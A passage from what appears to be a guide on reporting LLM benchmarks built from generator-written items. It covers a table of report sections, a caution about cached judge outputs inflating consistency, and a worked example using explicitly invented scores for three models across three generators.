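| Filtering | Filter models, rules, and the numbers of items written and kept for each generator and question type |
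| Scoring | Judges, their assignment to items, and the formula for the final score |
| Overlaps | Ranked models that also planned, wrote, filtered or judged, and the treatment of their own items |
| Agreement | Rank correlations between generators, with a same-generator baseline for each |
| Uncertainty | Margins of error for the gaps between models, including the interaction |
| Scores | The full model-by-generator matrix |

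When a generator writes a second set for the baseline, the team should confirm that the text is newly generated. When Anand first repeated judgments, the service returned stored copies for 99.8% of them, which made the judges seem perfectly consistent.

The matrix takes little space. This one uses invented scores for three models, with 300 items from each generator and ranks in parentheses.

| Evaluated model | Generator X | Generator Y | Generator Z | Mean |
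|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 74 (1) | 66 (2) | 70 (2) | 70 |
| Q | 71 (2) | 68 (1) | 71 (1) | 70 |
| R | 65 (3) | 61 (3) | 60 (3) | 62 |
| Mean of the models | 70 | 65 | 67 | 67.3 |

The bottom row shows that X wrote the easiest items. P and Q have the same mean, and each leads with some generators, so they should share first place. R is last with every generator, at least 5 points behind the next model.
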